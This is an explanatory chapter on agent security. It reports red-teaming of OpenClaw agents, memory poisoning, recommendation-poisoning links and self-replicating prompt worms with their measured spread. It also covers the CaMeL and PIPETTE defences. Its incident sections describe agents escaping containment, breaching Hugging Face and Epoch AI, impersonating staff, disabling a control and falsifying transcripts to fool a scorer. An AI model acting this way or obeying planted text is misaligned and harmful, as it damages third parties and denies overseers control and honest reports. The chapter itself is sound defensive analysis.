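Triedman and colleagues gave their groups one task at a time. In contrast, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran continuously and dealt with many people. (The review by Truong-Le and colleagues has the same title but is a different work.) Shapira's team set up six OpenClaw agents, four on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, the chat service Discord, permanent storage and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

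The agents often obeyed people other than their owners. One gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, sent it with the number included.

In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, which did not include the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory files and gave them administrative access.

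Although the agent's suspicion did not carry over between channels, planted rules could persist across sessions. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded to check the date, Ash followed them. On one holiday, it tried to make another agent shut down by sending it a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

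Ash then shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, although neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. Ash had stored a link to the document rather than a copy, so the researcher could change the rules without going through Ash again. A hostile MCP server can similarly change a tool's description after the user has approved it.

Other attempts failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread false news of a data wipe. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

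Agents can pass on warnings too. A researcher asked each of the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After they posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests from then on.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence, however. When a researcher claimed that their owner's accounts had been stolen, the agents Doug and Mira rightly disbelieved the claim. But they checked it by asking the owner on Discord, whose account there a thief would have controlled. Each also treated the other's agreement as support for its own conclusion.

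These cases show that the failures can happen. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and did not estimate how often the failures occur. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because OpenClaw's scheduling features kept failing, so the study provides little evidence about how such agents behave when left alone.

### How planted text persists in memory

Ash's constitution is an example of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in an agent's stored notes so that it affects later sessions. The attack has four steps:

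1. **Writing.** While doing some other task, the agent reads the attacker's text and saves part of it. The text may ask to be saved, or the agent may include it in a summary.
2. **Storage.** The note stays in a file or database after the session ends. Unless the software records where a note came from, only the words remain.
3. **Recall.** In a later session, the program copies the note into the context. Some programs load certain files every time, and others search for notes relevant to the user's question.
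4. **Obedience.** The model reads the note alongside the user's real preferences and acts on it.

Suppose the kettle agent from the first section saves a note that its user trusts a certain shop. Weeks later, the note doesn't show whether that claim came from the user or a product review. The original page is no longer in the context, so a filter that checks incoming pages has nothing to inspect. An investigator would need the log of the session in which the agent wrote the note, because the later session's log contains no outsider's text.

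*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long planted instructions last in OpenClaw. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating rules in a file that it loads into the system prompt at the start of every session, without checking who wrote each rule. In each of 90 trials, the researchers planted an instruction in this file and restarted the agent five times. The instruction was still in the file after the fifth restart in every trial. On average, the agents carried it out after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on how it had reached them.

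The perfect persistence is unsurprising, because a file normally stays the same until someone changes it. The more useful results are that no agent removed the instruction on its own and that most kept obeying it. The test used the file with the most authority in OpenClaw, so the same text might have had a weaker effect in an agent's ordinary notes, which have less authority.

Shared memory increases the damage. Deng and colleagues note that several users or services may draw on one store, such as a company's knowledge base. One planted entry can then influence many people's agents without the attacker having to reach each one.

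### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant text in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt. Besides any request for a summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations unrelated to the page.

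Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools exist for making them. These figures count attempts and do not show how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether its later advice changed. Microsoft says only that the prompts attempt to plant instructions, while The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the method as "permanently skewing" recommendations.

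As in the Nx compromise, the instruction can reach the model as the user's own request, so training the model to ignore commands in web pages would not help. The product could instead show the whole prompt before sending it, or ask the user before saving anything from a prompt that came with a link.

The harm from one biased recommendation is usually small, but the user may never discover it. A person who asks for a good accountant and gets a reasonable answer has no reason to suspect a button she clicked a month earlier. She could find the entry if her assistant lets her view its saved memories and she thinks to look.

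### Prompts that copy themselves

A planted instruction can include an order to pass the whole text on to other agents. Each agent that obeys becomes a new source, so the text can spread without further action by the attacker. Such a prompt resembles a computer worm and would fall under the systemic class in the Google DeepMind map.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an email could spread instructions from one AI assistant to another. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm called Morris II and tested it in a simulated company where each person's email was handled by an AI assistant with access to past mail. According to Triedman and colleagues, the worm's prompts extracted confidential data from one mailbox after another, but their success depended on the model and on how the assistant searched old mail. Cohen's team also built a filter to detect outgoing emails that were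 too similar to earlier ones in the chain. Also in 2024, Lee and Tiwari found that self-copying prompts led groups of GPT-4o agents to take harmful actions more than 80 per cent of the time.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a prompt like Morris II stops spreading when the assistant no longer retrieves the infected email. Their worm, AgentWorm, avoids this limit by using the agent's memory. A hijacked OpenClaw agent in a group chat persuades another agent to add a harmful command and a rule to its own file of operating rules. The command runs at each restart, and the rule tells the agent to pass on both additions during ordinary conversation.

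The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with five models, three routes and three harmful commands. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim stored the text, ran the command after a restart and then passed the text on. The worm was allowed three attempts per victim and succeeded in 63 per cent of trials overall, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. On the first attempt alone, the rates for those two models were 22 and 62 per cent.

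In a separate test, the researchers followed 30 chains of infection for each route, for up to five hops from one agent to the next.

| Route | Success across five models | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| A malicious skill from the marketplace | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| Text copied from agent to agent in chat | 55% | 3.0 hops |

The worm weakened after a few hops when agents copied its text in chat, because each model reworded it slightly and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer. A web page or skill, by contrast, delivers exactly the same text every time.

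Attackers may be able to overcome this. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing. The worm spread between different agent programs in three-hop chains without user action. Zhang and colleagues also adapted their worm to a second program, Hermes Agent, where 57 per cent of trials succeeded despite a scanner that checks skills before installation.

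They then tested defences on four of the models. Written warnings in the agent's files reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent at best. Blocking shell commands stopped the harmful command every time, but agents still stored and passed on the text at almost the usual rate. A user who saw no damage would not know her agent was infecting others.

Only OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, so changes to the rules file disappear when the session ends. Changes the user wants to keep could be lost too. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. That sample included templates and old backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

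### When a self-copying prompt spreads

Whether such a prompt spreads depends on how many further agents each hijacked agent hijacks on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. In its simplest form,

R = contacts × chance of obeying

Contacts are the agents that receive the text from one hijacked agent. The chance of obeying is the probability that a contact accepts the text and passes it on.

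Suppose each hijacked agent has 20 contacts and each contact has a 4 per cent chance of obeying. Then R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent hijacks 0.8 others on average, those hijack 0.64, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

The outbreak reaches five agents on average before it ends. If the chance that an agent obeys is 8 per cent, each infected agent infects 1.6 others on average (R = 1.6), so each round is larger than the last. The tenth round alone would add about 110 agents, and the total would keep growing until the worm ran out of new agents to reach.

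Even then, growth is not certain, since the first agent may hijack no others, for example. If the outcome of each contact is independent, an outbreak with these numbers dies out by chance about one time in three. An attacker can make growth more likely by starting with several agents.

With 20 contacts, R reaches the threshold of 1 when the chance of obeying is 5 per cent. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a large difference if it moves R below 1. Reducing contacts works equally well. If the chance of obeying is 8 per cent, cutting contacts from 20 to 10 lowers R from 1.6 to 0.8, which is another reason to use Costello's separate teams.

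Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent reaches five others in every round of conversation. Given the success rates they measured, R per round is 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. They project that about 95 per cent or more of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would stay infected if owners cleaned 5 per cent of infected agents each round. If owners cleaned half, 37 to 58 per cent would stay infected. These projections depend on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per round and half the infected agents cleaned, the same model predicts that the worm dies out.

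The simple formula leaves out several factors that slow an outbreak. Agents in the same group share contacts, so many messages reach agents that are already infected. Owners notice and clean their agents, and a model's provider may be able to block a known text for all its customers at once. The text can also weaken as agents reword it. Zhang and colleagues also expect their worm to spread more slowly in real chats, because other messages divide the agents' attention and people may intervene.

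How far a worm spreads also depends on differences between models. An average of 8 per cent could mean that every agent obeys about one time in twelve, or that 8 per cent of agents run a model that always obeys and the rest never do. In the second case, the worm can spread quickly at first but cannot infect more than 8 per cent of the agents. On a network where nearly all agents run the vulnerable model, it could infect almost all of them.

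Other omissions make the formula underestimate how far a worm can spread. A hijacked agent can try to infect the same contact again, and an attacker who controls a linked page can improve the worm's text during the outbreak. A few agents with thousands of contacts can also keep a worm spreading when the average agent has too few.

### From the laboratory to real networks

Morris II ran in a simulated mail system and AgentWorm on a private network. These tests show that self-copying prompts can work, including on an agent program that many people use, but they don't show that any are circulating. None of the cases described here is a confirmed outbreak. This is only weak evidence that no outbreak has happened, since owners have little reason to investigate an agent that passes on text without doing visible damage.

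Some parts of these attacks exist outside laboratories. Attackers have published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace that AgentWorm's most successful route depends on, and companies are trying to write to assistants' memories. Neither example includes an agent that passes the instruction on.

Agents can coordinate harmful actions while pursuing an assigned task, so coordination among them is also not proof of a worm or any outside attacker.

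### Three cases by the five questions

| Question | ServiceNow Now Assist | "Summarize with AI" buttons | AgentWorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? | A user who can open support tickets | A company, which controls the link on its own page | Anyone who can post in a shared chat or publish a skill |
| How does the attack reach the agent? | An agent reads the ticket and a second agent receives the work | The user clicks the button, which submits a prompt | A message from a hijacked agent, then the victim's own rules file |
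| What privileges does the agent have? | Those of the user who started the task, possibly an administrator | The ability to save notes and advise the user | Files, command line and messaging accounts |
| What harm follows? | Exfiltration of records; a new administrator account | Biased recommendations in later conversations | Any command the attacker chooses, and infection of other agents |
| Who could notice? | The administrator, from changed records; the company, from logs of agents' actions | The user, by reading the assistant's saved memories | The owner, by checking the rules file; people in the chat |
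| Exploited or demonstrated? | Demonstrated | Attempted by 31 companies; effect unknown | Demonstrated on an isolated network |

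## Agents that attack websites without being hijacked

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exchanged messages and divided the work, but no outsider had planted instructions for them. They broke in while trying to pass a test, so the harm was self-initiated.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", data that the target software protects. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a restricted environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got out of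 it.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, obtained production passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody did. The agents also used exposed passwords belonging to customers of other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

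OpenAI invited the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board had joined the attack.

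An agent that found the board on 11 July came to a project that was already running, with tools it could borrow and jobs it could take. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Like hijacked agents, the late arrivals were drawn in by text that others had written. However, the writers were agents taking the same test and were working toward the same result.

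### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that marks the test) worked.

The investigators argue that stolen answers would have been of little use to the agents, who had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

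The two accounts may partly describe different stages. OpenAI records requests on 8 July for public material about its tests, three days before the break-in. The investigators' account fits the later stage better because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. But their evidence is limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

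### Missed warnings

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had recognised the intruder as an autonomous agent but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) counts this week-long delay among the most stunning findings.

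OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, they found that agents had taken control of that service. They shut the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The larger failure was in how people responded to the alerts, since the monitoring had worked well enough to raise them.

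### The impossible task at Epoch AI

In October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company studying how agents behave when they cannot complete a task. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes that Epoch did not independently verify this.

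Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to ten problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The problems did not exist, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents were also instructed repeatedly never to give up or stop. Trajectory Labs says it never told them to break into a site or pose as anyone's employees.

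On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live site for administrators' passwords and the private logs of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed and set up a "hotline" where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy address Epoch had prepared. They also attempted an SQL injection. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

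The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the live site again. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October in which the agents had internet access, and its real systems received more than 65,000 additional requests. In the final tests, which had no network, the agents tried to switch off a simulated control that blocked their connection, and succeeded in all three completed runs. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

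Epoch lost far less than Hugging Face, but its case is more worrying in one respect. Trajectory Labs used a model that Google sells, if the model was identified correctly, and left on the safeguards that come with it, whereas OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards and one of the two models was never meant for release.

### A German wiki and government websites

In the spring of 2026, agents also used a small, volunteer-run German wiki to store and exchange messages. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, reports about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look up information on the web over several rounds. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and some impersonated the wiki's moderators. The researchers think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked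 Hugging Face.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found traces of similar behaviour in public records of web requests. Agents had made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives. On other sites, they did not try to hack but sometimes broke the usage rules. The agents seem to have been trying to get data that was already public, and the researchers found no case in which they obtained anything else.

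Incident reports do not show how common this behaviour is, because nobody counts the agents that ran into an obstacle and gave up.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Task | Internet access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Software attacks, many of which no model had ever completed | Not intended | Hugging Face; OpenAI a week after the attack ended |
| Epoch AI | Answers to problems that do not exist | Allowed at first | Epoch the same day; Trajectory Labs from the transcripts |
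| German wiki | Looking up information over several rounds | Needed for the task | The wiki's owner, who deleted messages; outside researchers months later |
| Government sites | Apparently, collecting public data | Needed for the task | Outside researchers, from public records |

Impossible tasks strongly influence this behaviour but are not necessary for it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Nothing indicates that the tasks at the wiki and the government sites were impossible. Slow or awkward access to information may have been enough to prompt the agents' behaviour there.

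The other two shared features are less informative than they look. An agent without internet access cannot attack a stranger's website, so every known case involves access. And if a company watches its agents closely and stops them in time, there may be no incident to report. Comparing agents within one test gives better evidence. OpenAI did this and found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to probe their surroundings and end up on the message board.

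### Faulty tests, rewarded persistence or misaligned aims

A badly built test can be enough to cause an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which a model had to help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular, which designs such tests, had invented the company but later discovered that the company's name matched a real domain. A model that followed its instructions exactly could have attacked that domain instead of the intended test target.

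The test's faults explain less of the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face case. ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included impossible tasks, which put the agents under pressure. But nothing in the test directed the agents to Hugging Face, and they could have reported that they could not complete the task.

OpenAI's review of its own training suggests why they didn't. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a social media post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its surroundings, found an unintended way to change the time, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original, and earned its reward by getting access to the original and copying it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

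This closely matches the behaviour in July. A model that has earned rewards for working around missing tools will probably try the same when it cannot pass a test honestly. But the finding is a correlation within a training run, and OpenAI was searching the records for behaviour it already suspected. A comparison with a model trained without those rewards would be stronger evidence.

The third explanation is that the agents had aims their developers did not want. The transcripts contain evidence for this. Agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task, and many studied how to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the other agents. Shortly after the attack, the evidence had seemed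 to be against this explanation. Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Carreira's remark can still be right about damage, since the agents were trying to pass a test and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is a narrower claim than saying that the agents had lasting aims of their own, such as gaining power. The published evidence for such aims is thin. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. The agents did not all behave alike. A reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the case of one that judged the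 attack malicious and stayed out of it.

These explanations complement each other. Training made the agents likely to look for ways around obstacles, the impossible tasks gave them an obstacle, and weak containment let them reach a third party's servers. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Fixing the tests would therefore only partly help. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks by accident, for example by asking for a room in a full hotel.

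How often agents in everyday use would react this way is uncertain. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software from its coding product in preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise other systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The Epoch case is a reason for caution about such figures, because it happened even though Trajectory Labs had left the model's safeguards on. The comparison is loose, since the models came from different companies and Trajectory Labs had urged its agents never to stop.

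A few reports concern agents in ordinary use. NewCore, which sells security for agents, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to open apps on its employees' accounts, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. None of the attempts succeeded. One employee had told the agent four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

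### Agents with a malicious operator

Some attacks look like those by hijacked agents, but the person using the agent intends the harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. A few of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

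GTG-1002's operators falsely told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security company, while OpenAI's agents were taking an actual security test. A model's reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to whether its operator is honest, because a deceived agent can record a legitimate purpose for a criminal job. Investigators also need to know who wrote the request and who chose the target. GTG-1002's operators picked their victims, but OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face by themselves.

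OpenAI expects criminals to copy the methods its agents used in July and use them deliberately. Attackers would then get the persistence and teamwork seen at Hugging Face without supervising each step. OpenAI presents this as a forecast. It also has an interest in describing the breach as a sign of a general change rather than its own mistake.

### What a website owner can tell from the traffic

A site's operators can often recognise automation from logs of what a visitor requested and how fast. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, far more than a person could produce by hand in a weekend. But recognising automation does not establish the motive, because an SQL injection looks the same whether it comes from a hijacked agent, a spy's agent or one trying to finish a mathematics test.

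The data an intruder looks for is a better clue. The agents that targeted Epoch tried more than 200 times to reach the logs of FrontierMath evaluations, which suggests that someone had asked for benchmark answers. But a company that wanted to inflate its own model's score might go after the same logs. The agents' messages to Epoch's hotline are further evidence, because the agents described what they wanted. But many of them also lied about who they were, and a malicious operator could have its agents send identical messages.

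Hugging Face identified its attacker only after comparing records with OpenAI. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords in files that its agents had stored with another service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had until then treated the attack as a crime and gone to the police. After learning who was responsible, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

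In the first hours, the owner should respond in much the same way whatever the attack's origin, by blocking the traffic, keeping the logs and replacing any exposed passwords. The origin matters later, when the owner needs to know whom to contact and who should pay.

### Identifying agents and reporting incidents

A program can identify itself in a line of text sent with each web request, but it can easily give a false name. A digital signature would be harder to forge. An operator could sign its agents' requests with a secret key and publish a matching key, which sites could use to check who sent them. A site could then complain to the operator or block all its agents at once.

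Signatures would work best for agents that stay within their limits. At Hugging Face, many requests passed through other people's accounts and services, so those requests would have carried somebody else's identity or none. The agents on the German wiki said they were OpenAI's, but the claim was unsigned, so the researchers had to look for other evidence that it was true.

Some site owners have begun to address agents directly. Many sites have a security.txt file that says where to report security flaws. Willison (2026) reproduces a note for AI agents that Hugging Face added to its file. The note tells agents looking for flaws that a security benchmark is available on GitHub, so there is "no need to hack us". It is partly a joke, but it relies on the same weakness as a planted instruction. An agent trying to fool a scorer would have little reason to obey it.

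Operators also need to warn the owners of affected sites, but they have not done so consistently. Trajectory Labs contacted Epoch within a day. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But according to a Reuters report that Willison quotes, OpenAI did not make the wiki incident public for weeks after learning of it. He also links to a later report in which three of the wiki researchers describe an undisclosed attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a store of software packages. If that report is right, OpenAI was wrong to call the Hugging Face breach the first known case of agents attacking together without authorisation.

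METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In METR's own inquiry, OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, which shows how much such work depends on the company's consent. One critic in the online discussion of the investigators' report called for the kind of access that official crash investigators have, required by law if companies refuse to grant it.

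Testers can also prevent some of these incidents. Trajectory Labs admitted starting without Epoch's consent and relying too much on the model's own safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. It now advises other researchers to use fully isolated environments, even for models already on sale and for tests unrelated to hacking.

Courts may soon have to decide who is liable for harm an agent causes. About a dozen US states are suing OpenAI, and California's complaint of 17 November alleges inadequate oversight, citing the Hugging Face breach as evidence. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation's request for comment. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told the outlet that whoever releases an agent should be responsible for what it does, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone.

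### The three incidents by the five questions

The first row gives the pressure in the task in place of an adversary.

| Question | Hugging Face | Epoch AI | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pressure in the task produced the behaviour? | Tasks that no model had solved, and a scorer the agents wanted to fool | Problems that do not exist, and orders never to stop | Repeated lookups that were easier with shared answers |
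| How did the attack start? | Agents got out of a restricted environment and inferred that the site held useful material | Agents looked for the answers on the benchmark owner's site | Agents found a site on which they could post |
| What privileges did the agents have? | A command line, then passwords they found exposed on the internet | Internet access | Web access and a command line |
| What harm followed? | Theft of passwords, private code and some internal data | Probing and impersonation; no private data accessed | Thousands of unwanted posts and work for a volunteer |
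| Who could notice? | Hugging Face, from its logs; OpenAI, from alerts it received in June and July | Epoch, from its traffic; Trajectory Labs, from transcripts | The wiki's owner; OpenAI |

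## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do: the CaMeL design

Many of the attacks in earlier sections worked because a model followed instructions that an attacker had planted. Defenders can try to make the model ignore such instructions, or build the agent so that following them does little harm. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the second approach.

### Why training and filtering fall short

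Training and filters reduce attack success rates, but an attacker who keeps revising an attack can often get past them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Nasr's team assumed attackers with ample computing power, so an ordinary fraudster may not match these rates. Still, a near-zero success rate against a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop someone who keeps revising them.

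One response is to collect more attacks and train the model on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection gives a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33 per cent and collected 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

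| Model and training method | Trained on the larger collection | Trained on the smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-8B, supervised training | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 5 | 6 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but only the first gap was large. The study is therefore better evidence that extra attacks may not help than that they weaken the defence. The test was also hard, because the team chose these 40 tasks after simple attacks had already worked on them, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

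He and colleagues think both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so the model learned to resist those tricks and little else. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, on average, on the two small models. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still hijacked up to 4 of the 40 tasks. These attackers used a small model to write their attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

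Filters can also make an agent much less useful. Help Net Security describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags. It blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent with PIPETTE. The discarded documents also held information the agent needed.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing an assistant between two models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system by having the first model write a program and adding software that controls how the program runs.

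Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, illustrate the division with a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague. It never sees the notes.
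2. The interpreter, a piece of conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same labels, because its content came from the notes.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a rule to the recipient and the contents. For example, the rule may allow the email only if the recipient may read everything in it. The interpreter then sends the email or refuses.

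Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the agent to forward them to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only produce text, which the program will treat as the summary. The attacker can therefore spoil the summary but cannot add an action, such as sending a second email, because the program has no step for it.

The labels are necessary when an attacker can influence a value that the plan uses. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to "whoever requested it in the meeting", the program must get the address from the notes. An attacker could then replace the address without changing the plan. The interpreter can block the message because the new recipient is not on the list of permitted readers.

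*CaMeL* stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's capabilities as records of each value's sources and permitted readers. The name recalls Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, which tied a user's permission to a particular file. CaMeL similarly ties permission to each piece of data, so general permission to send email doesn't by itself allow the agent to send these notes to a stranger.

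The interpreter's decision does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a deterministic guarantee, in contrast to the probabilistic protection of training and filters. To make the tracking possible, CaMeL limits the planning model to a simplified form of Python. The model cannot define its own functions in this version, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026).

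### Security and lost usefulness on AgentDojo

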